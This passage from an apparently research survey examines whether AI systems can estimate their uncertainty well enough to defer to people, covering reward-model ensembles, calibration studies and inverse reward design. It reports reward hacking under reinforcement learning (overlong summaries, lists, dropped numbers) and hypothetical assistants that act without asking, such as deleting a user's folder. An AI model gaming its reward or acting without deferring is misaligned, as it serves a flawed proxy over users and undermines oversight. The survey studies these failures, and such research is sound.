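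The five models' scores also vary no more for the winning draft than for other drafts, because the search tends to select drafts that all five overrate. If the models' errors were identical, all five would give any one draft the same score, and the scores would not vary however large the errors were.

Shared errors can arise from chance as well as bias. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) consider responses that appear in very few comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer a response whose reward is lower by 1 about 27% of the time, so if it appears in only one comparison, it has about a 27% chance of a perfect record in the data. An accurate uncertainty estimate would reflect how little data there is. But if every member of an ensemble trains on the same comparisons, they all learn from the same lucky result. If each member gets a different half of the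 data, as in Gleave and Irving's experiments, some members never see that result.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several common methods of training a language model directly on preferences can fail for this reason. They construct cases with three options where more than half of the data covers the best option, yet a single comparison involving a poor option can spoil the result. The trained model then has a probability of about 10% or more of falling at least 0.15 short of the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof shows that keeping the trained model close to the original one, as many developers do to prevent reward hacking, is not always enough.

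### Ensembles under optimisation

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether disagreement among reward models could restrain the search for high-scoring answers. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the choices of a gold model with 7 billion parameters, then compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

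| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, and all models overrate it | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When one of the five models overrates the bad response, the average ranks it above the good one, but the two cautious rules do not. When all five overrate it, every rule ranks it above the good one.

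In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold score did not fall under either cautious rule as the number of responses grew. This held even when Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With averaging, the score did fall when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones.

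In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model removed it. Removing the problem with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. When training maximised the average score, the variance almost tripled with correct labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. The ensemble's uncertainty thus grew as the language model moved towards responses that some members overrated, as the off-switch argument requires. With noisy labels, penalising the variance limited the rise to about 20%.

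However, the gold model defined what counted as good in these experiments. If it scored answers higher for being long, a proxy that learned to do the same would have made no error. Human choices can contain similar patterns that do not reflect what people really want, and every reward model trained on those choices may learn them.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarising news accurately, they trained the models on examples labelled for whether one text supports another. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

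On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models, for example, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with separate pretraining had to choose the best of 16 responses to a prompt in either of the first two tasks, they chose different responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree even more, especially when it let the language model drift far from the original. A developer who checked only accuracy on familiar data would have missed these differences.

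Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, a larger reward model rated the best-of-n winners above ordinary outputs 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked them, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining had. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining limits what an ensemble can detect.

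Yet even separate pretraining did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five cases in which reinforcement learning changed the outputs drastically and every member of the ensemble scored the change as an improvement:

- The assistant began to answer with lists. They appeared in about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons, whether people preferred or rejected them, and in roughly half of the answers after training against the ensemble.
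- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
- Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the posts.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which lowers the risk of getting one wrong.

The reward models had learned weak patterns from their training data and extended them far beyond it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Hein and colleagues proved that many single classifiers become more confident far from their data, and the ensemble results suggest that adding more networks does not reliably fix this.

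The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the judge. A language model that had not been trained on the same comparisons detected more than the larger reward model, which had been trained on them. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models can share their errors, just as members of an ensemble can share each other's.

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates thus stay reliable under search only for errors that its members make separately. An assistant that uses such an ensemble to decide when to ask might check with the user about a strange answer that fooled one reward model, but it would send her an overlong summary without asking, because all the reward models overrate it. That does little harm, but reward models for more consequential actions could also share errors.

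### Newer methods and larger models

Later researchers have tried to get better uncertainty estimates from each reward model. *RewardUQ* compared four methods:

- an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one shared language model;
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a language model;
- dropout sampling;
- a Bayesian last layer.

It tested the scoring networks and the Bayesian last layer on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the other two methods on models with up to 4 billion.

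Each method gives a range for a response's score. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses in a comparison do not overlap. The overall measure rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the small scoring networks did better on one training dataset. The choice of starting language model made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

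In a detailed analysis of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1. That may be good enough for ranking responses, but it still allows the errors that matter in the off-switch game. The robot in the earlier example had a calibration error of only 0.07, yet it wrongly acted without waiting because it was 97% sure when it was right only 90% of the time.

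Larger models brought diminishing gains on the overall measure, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Small models more often gave predictions near 50%, but their confident predictions were also slightly overconfident. All these tests used fixed comparisons and none involved reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether any method's uncertainty estimates would remain reliable when a system is optimized for high scores.

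*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses uncertainty during that search. It starts from a common training algorithm that generates a group of responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a wordy one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and pulls the average up to 9. The good answer is then 0.15 standard deviations below the average and the wordy one 1.66 above it, so training discourages the good answer and encourages the wordy one.

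Their reward model predicts a range for each score and uses conformal prediction to adjust its width. A wide range indicates a noisy score, and training multiplies that response's influence by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Signal variance measures the real differences in quality within the group. If a response's noise variance is nine times the signal variance, its influence falls to a tenth of what it would be without noise. Like the correction for the optimizer's curse, this weighting works only if the system has accurate estimates of how large the errors are.

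On fixed datasets, narrower ranges went with more accurate predictions. Pan and colleagues tested their method on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with helpfulness ratings. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges, the predicted scores explained 54% of the variation in the ratings. A reward model with no uncertainty estimate explained 36% on a random half, and the best competing methods reached 53%.

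The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the results table covers only fixed datasets, and the paper leaves broader tests with reinforcement learning to future work. Pan and colleagues calibrate the ranges on data like the training data, so they warn that a severe distribution shift during training could make the ranges unreliable. Searching for high scores tends to produce such a shift. If the wordy answer in their example received a narrow range, the formula would barely reduce that answer's influence.

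Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask how a system should turn an uncertain reward into a single score. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than the model believes but pays a price for departing from those beliefs. The resulting score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the possible rewards r. If β is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average. As β falls towards zero, the result approaches the lowest possible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. These three cases correspond to the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested.

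If eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 1, the formula gives −0.46, a negative result even though eight of the scores are positive. The variance rule gives −0.08, which is fairly close. With β = 0.25, the formula gives −1.60, but the variance rule gives −3.92, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance rule can therefore give too low a value when the scores fall into separate clusters.

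Accounting for uncertainty can make a system less cautious. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian derivation, without the adversary, gives the same formula with the signs reversed. For a normal distribution, the variance divided by 2β is then added to the score instead of subtracted from it, so the system would favor responses whose scores are more uncertain.

Their paper contains no experiments, but it identifies practical limits on the cautious version. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, even if the models' scores are independent draws from the right distribution. The penalty helps only if the variance reflects the models' actual uncertainty. If all ten models give a bad response a score of 2, the variance is zero, so the formula returns 2 for every value of β.

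### When people disagree with each other

Reward models can also agree because they have all learned exactly how opinion is divided, which still leaves a system unsure what a particular person wants. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's feedback learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and harms the low-income students a great deal.

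Suppose 80% of students lose 1 from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 10, so a mention is worth 1.2 on average. A reward model trained only on comparisons will still score an answer with the mention 1.39 lower, because four out of five students prefer an answer without it. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will converge on this figure, and their epistemic uncertainty about the pooled preference will correctly vanish.

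The chatbot is still uncertain which kind of student it is talking to. In the off-switch game, acting at once would be worth 1.2, while letting a student who knows what she wants decide would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the incentive to wait is 0.8. A system that relied on the pooled reward model would assign a high probability to the mention being unwanted and would drop it without asking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives, so it depends more on how often people prefer a response than on how strongly they prefer it. They also prove that, even with unlimited data, no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the average value, because a comparison does not record how much a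 person cares.

Their alternative has the reward model output a range of possible values for each response. In one version, this range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. If people disagree about a response in ways that its mean cannot explain, training makes its σ larger. This spread is aleatoric, because it represents differences between people or between their standards.

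One test of the idea used a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models were given no labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. In models trained on one standard, the responses explained 89% or 77% of the variation in value, depending on the standard. In a model trained on both, they explained only 53%, so the method detected the conflict.

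The conflict matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. For a version that predicted a range of values, the figure was 32.1% when Siththaranjan and colleagues used the average of the range and 13.4% when they used a value near the bottom. With the lower value, accuracy on harmless requests stayed at 66.2%. Each test offered only two answers, so it does not show whether the wide ranges would stay wide in a search through thousands of answers.

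Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that these ranges do not measure ignorance. If the admissions chatbot received a kind of question missing from its training data, its reward model might predict a narrow range because the data contained no disagreement about it. The members of an ensemble might give different predictions for that question, but they would have no reason to differ about the Pell Grant. A system that used both estimates could have grounds to ask in either case, as long as the ensemble's members did not all make the same mistake.

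## Measurements of confidence in language models

Developers use reward models mainly during training, whereas an assistant deciding whether to check with its user relies on its own confidence. Researchers have measured this confidence mostly on questions of fact. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had language models judge whether a proposed answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), large models were reasonably well calibrated in aggregate on this test. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then found that RLHF had made the model less well calibrated than the base model, which had learned only to predict text. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, write that this finding helped establish calibration as the standard test of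 a language model's confidence.

### Confidence and difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

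The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the actual average was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the actual average was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

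The table gives LifeEval results for six of the models. The last column shows how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A value near 1 means the model's confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | Expected calibration error | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
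| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on this test, and every model in the table came within four percentage points of that. The models were therefore about equally accurate on lifespans, but some gave far better estimates of how likely they were to be right. The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The five reasoning models in the study had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated more closely with the real probability, at 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

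Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the chat models included some older and much smaller ones. But Matta and colleagues found a similar effect within a single model. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a related measure of calibration error fell by 22%.

For a system that defers, overconfidence on the hardest questions matters less than its size suggests. If gains and losses are equal and the human errs 5% of the time, the robot in the off-switch game waits at any confidence between 5% and 95%, so it would wait at both 34.2% and 9.6%. Overconfidence is harmful near the top of the scale, where it can raise the robot's confidence above 95% and lead it to act without waiting. Averages by difficulty level do not show how often a model was wrong when it stated 95% or more.

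Rounding causes another problem. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports, and the reasoning models did so in 61.1%. If a bad outcome is ten times as large as a good one, the robot should act without waiting only when its confidence is above about 99.5%. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% reports both 98% and 99.9% as 100%, so the robot acts in both cases, though it should wait at 98%.

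### Guessing and declining in late 2026

For current models, the most useful public figures come from a test of whether a model answers when it should decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs the test on new models. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. It also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

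wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One gets 30 wrong and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 75%. The other gets 5 wrong and declines 35, so its rate is 12.5%.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. The first three rates in the table are the lowest that Artificial Analysis listed at the start of November 2026. The two rates for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 follows from its published scores. It answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, out of the 32% it did not get right.

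| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% |

The models that know the most guess more than some models that know less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the early November list, and only Claude Fable 5.2 has higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong. It was therefore right about 93% of the time when it answered, compared with about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who relied on unchecked answers would get more than three times as many errors per answer from Claude Fable 5.1.

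A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of its answers and answers all 100 questions, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines, but its net score of 20 beats the zero it would get by declining everything. A low rate can also come from declining almost everything. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave the lowest rate, 1%, to a model with only a billion parameters. The rate depends both on how well a model detects gaps in its knowledge and on how confident it must be before it answers.

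Developers seem to have a lot of control over hallucination rates. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The question set has changed since then, but not nearly enough to explain a fall from 88% to 4% in Google's models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the company's general ranking to fewer hallucinations.

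### Why training rewards confidence

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess because training and evaluation reward them for always producing an answer, an explanation summarised by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that learns from such scores will learn to guess. The scores also don't reward it for marking its guesses as guesses, because they don't depend on stated confidence.

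Developers usually train reasoning models by giving them problems in mathematics or programming, checking their answers automatically and rewarding the correct ones. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), this reward does not produce calibration, and models trained this way are systematically overconfident. *Position* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case in *Confidence Before Answering*. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved about 14% of a set of mathematics problems with a calibration error of 0.77, which implies an average confidence of about 90%.

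Human feedback may add to the problem. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, RLHF will teach models to sound confident. The evidence is mixed. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that had undergone further RLHF, using 200 questions per task and measuring confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers. Calibration error fell slightly after RLHF, from 0.365 to 0.325. But the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. On this evidence, RLHF removed the model's already weak ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a loss that a developer measuring only calibration would have missed.

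Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is a plausible cause of poor calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. On 1,000 ordinary exam questions, the calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so despite the paper's title, the experiment did not produce a collapse in calibration.

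The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from sycophancy either. The margins of error are wide enough to include an effect several times larger, and Sahoo notes that the model resisted the training. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The exam questions also contained no opinion from a user, so the experiment did not measure confidence when sycophancy would matter most, just after someone has told the model what they think.

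### Rewarding accurate confidence

If ordinary rewards take no account of stated confidence, developers can add one that does. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model state a confidence s between 0 and 1 after its answer. Li and colleagues give its reward as

c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 1 loses 0.30 on average through the squared term, and a model that states 0.7 loses 0.21. In general, if the true chance is p, stating s instead costs an extra (s − p)², so accuracy about its own chances is the best policy. A model that follows this policy earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it still gains by answering correctly.

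A model rewarded for calibration alone could give wrong answers with low confidence and still score well, as *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out. The first term of the reward is meant to prevent this.

This reward gives little incentive to correct the overconfidence that matters most for deference. The robot in an earlier example was right 90% of the time but 97% confident, so it acted when it should have waited. Under RLCR, that overconfidence would reduce its average reward by 0.07², or 0.0049, which is less than half a percent of the reward for one right answer. Training can leave errors of this size in place because removing them barely increases the reward.

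Reinforcement learning also tends to leave models' stated confidence bunched at a few values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that after training with RLCR and a related method, models still concentrate on the same few values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports heavy peaks at high confidence after three such methods, and that adding a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning flattened them. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead reads confidence directly from the model's output probabilities, rather than having the model write down one number. It reports better accuracy and calibration than the methods it compared against, in both mathematics and programming.

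Finlay and colleagues argue that a single number has to serve as two estimates. Before a model starts to reason, its confidence should reflect how likely it is to solve the problem, and afterwards, whether this particular answer is right. Their method, CALIBER, trains both estimates. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for its confidence beforehand is 0.75 on every attempt. The target afterwards is 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

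On a set of mathematics problems, CALIBER, which makes two estimates, cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best single-estimate method. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best. Matching each estimate to its own target helped most on tests unlike the training problems. Having two estimates is useful for deference because an assistant could use the first to decide whether to take on a task alone and the second to decide whether to show someone the result before acting on it.

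Li and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result on unfamiliar questions. They trained models, using only mathematics, to output a confidence estimate before each answer. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions that the training had not covered. Separate predictors trained on the model's internal states improved calibration in mathematics, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other subjects.

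### What the trained confidence tracks

A fall in calibration error does not show what a model has learned about itself. To study this, Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, the probability they would give to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers asked for confidence in words before training but read it from the network's internal state afterwards.

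They then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not it is the right one:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ largest possible entropy)

The two quantities separate when a model reliably chooses a wrong answer.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
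|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For one Qwen model, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered specialties absent from training, the same model's confidence followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The model gave high confidence on many questions that it almost always got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

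To check whether distance from the training data was responsible, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every subject. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence shifted steadily from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training questions. Consistency also appeared earlier in training.

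Yax and colleagues explain this by the information available to a model. A model can detect how strongly it favors its answer to any question, but it can learn that it tends to be wrong about a topic only from a record of its results on similar questions. Because its training text contains errors, it may favor a false answer as strongly as a true one and have no internal signal of the mistake.

This gap in self-knowledge is especially serious for a system that is meant to defer. An assistant that uses the consistency of its answers to decide when to defer will ask when it wavers, but it will act when it firmly holds a false belief on an unfamiliar subject, because its answers will be consistent. Taking more samples would not help, because they would agree, just as the members of a reward model ensemble agreed about summaries that were too long.

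The improvement Li and colleagues found on factual questions is compatible with this. Suppose a small model gets 10% of a hard set of questions right and states 80% confidence in every answer. If training lowers every stated figure to 15%, the calibration error falls from 0.70 to 0.05, but the figures still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues also report better discrimination between right and wrong answers, but consistency would produce some of that too, because models usually give more consistent answers when they are right. Neither study shows how far this applies to the largest models. Yax and colleagues tested only small ones, which answered without reasoning first.

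*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own, so the estimate may not reflect the model's own abilities in particular. Such an estimate can warn of questions that are hard for all models, but it will miss a weakness particular to one model. The paper also mentions an earlier result that points the other way, in which models with special training predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could.

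### Confidence that does not add up

The off-switch theorems assume that a robot has a single set of probabilities that obey the rules of probability. Matta and colleagues tested whether a language model's confidence obeys these rules, mainly using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. Only one answer to a factual question can be right, so the probabilities of the different answers should sum to 1. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to a question and asked the model for its confidence in each, the sum was about 6 on average. The model gave each answer a confidence close to 1 when shown that answer alone.

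Agreement among the samples was a much better measure of confidence, ranking right answers above wrong ones 82.5% of the time, compared with 55.9% for stated confidence. It also satisfies the rule about sums automatically, because it consists of shares of one total. But it broke other rules. Some questions take two steps, such as who the mother of a certain film's director is. Telling the model who the director is leaves only the second step, so the model should be at least as confident as before, but it was less confident on 31% of such questions.

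Part of that figure may be noise. If a model gives its favourite answer 80% of the time to both versions of a question, two counts out of 16 will still come out in the wrong order about 41% of the time. Confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first, but the two differed by 0.257 on average, which is harder to explain as noise. Rewording a question also changed confidence by 0.163 on average. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that such violations might come from the sampling instead of the model's beliefs, but either way the numbers can't serve as coherent probabilities.

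If an assistant's probability estimates are incoherent, whether it defers to the user can depend on how it frames a decision. Suppose it should ask before deleting a folder unless it is at least 95% sure that doing so is safe. It is 95% sure that the folder is only a backup, and 95% sure that the user doesn't need the backup if so. Together these give about a 90% chance that the deletion is safe, so it should ask. But if it estimates the safety of the deletion directly and gets 96%, it deletes the folder. A developer who calibrated its answers to each kind of question separately might never notice the conflict.

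### From facts to preferences

None of these experiments measured how sure a language model is of what a particular person wants, which is the uncertainty the off-switch argument depends on. The closest direct measurements are the calibration tests of reward models in the previous section, but those tests used predictions about raters in general, and nobody had yet optimised the responses against those predictions.

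Unreliable confidence about facts is evidence of unreliable confidence about preferences, because the same network produces both by the same means. If rewording a trivia question moves a model's confidence by 16 percentage points, there is little reason to expect its confidence about a user's wishes to be steadier. Reliable confidence about facts is weaker evidence that a model's confidence about preferences is reliable. LifeEval is the closest test to the problem of preferences, because the model has to predict something about one person from facts about a group, and even the best prediction is often wrong. The reasoning models did well on it, but published tables show how lifespans vary, and the models may have seen them in training. There are no such tables of how one user's wishes differ from those of other people with similar files.

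Consistency across samples is likely to mislead here too. If most people who keep old screen recordings are glad to lose them, a model may predict in every sample that this user will be too. Its confidence will then be high, with no internal sign that she is an exception. The model would need a record of her reactions to similar decisions to learn where its predictions about her fail, but an assistant that acts without asking collects few such reactions.

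Calibration training is also harder to apply to preferences than to mathematics. RLCR and CALIBER rely on a program that checks each answer, which works for mathematics. For preferences, a developer could replace the program with a reward model, but the assistant would then learn to predict the reward model's output. When the reward model overrated an action, the assistant would get the highest reward for being confident that people wanted it.

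In principle, researchers could test this directly by having an assistant record what it expects a user to choose, and how sure it is, before the user chooses. They would then measure how often it was wrong when it was at least 95% sure, separately for users like and unlike those in its training data. They would need several hundred cases from each group to detect rare errors. They would also need to account for users who choose by mistake, because a record of choices doesn't distinguish a wrong prediction about what someone wants from a right prediction about someone who pressed the wrong button.

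## Trials of systems that ask, abstain or defer when uncertain

An uncertainty estimate makes a system safer only if it affects what the system does. An assistant could correctly estimate a 10% chance that its user still wants a file and delete the file anyway. A planner can use an explicit estimate to compare its options, and a program can ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Developers can also train a system to ask without having an estimate they can inspect. Fixed thresholds and trained habits may both work less well on unfamiliar tasks.

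### A robot that distrusts its own reward

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the function as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through the lava.

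Rob instead works backwards to the goals that could have led Alice to write this function. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a function if it would make Rob behave well on her training map, judged by her true goals:

Pr(written function given true goals) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on the training map)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Her training map has no lava, so her reward function is equally consistent with wanting to avoid lava and wanting to seek it. Rob's uncertainty about lava therefore does not change.

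Despite that uncertainty, Rob would cross the lava if it maximised expected reward. Suppose that crossing shortens the trip, which adds 2 units of reward, and that Rob considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for the lava itself. The lava's average value is zero, so crossing looks better by 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have Rob sample possible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case, crossing is worth −8, so Rob goes around.

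The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Rob reliably avoided the lava when given a separate indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, Rob received only 50 numerical readings per square. The method still worked well when Alice's function used these readings directly. It did worse when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and based her function on the labels. Rob then had to find a weighted sum of the readings that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

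In these trials, explicitly estimating uncertainty about the reward changed the robot's behaviour in a situation its designer had never considered. But the robot avoided the unknown instead of deferring to the designer, and it would have avoided an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key improvement. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds such questions and has the agent plan cautiously while still learning from the answers. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies similar caution to a ground robot that learns the value of terrain by watching people.

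The method also needs at least one hypothesis that reasonably approximates the true reward. Rob considers only rewards that are weighted sums of its readings. If those readings were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would describe what Alice wants, and the true reward would again be missing from the ones Rob considers.

### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

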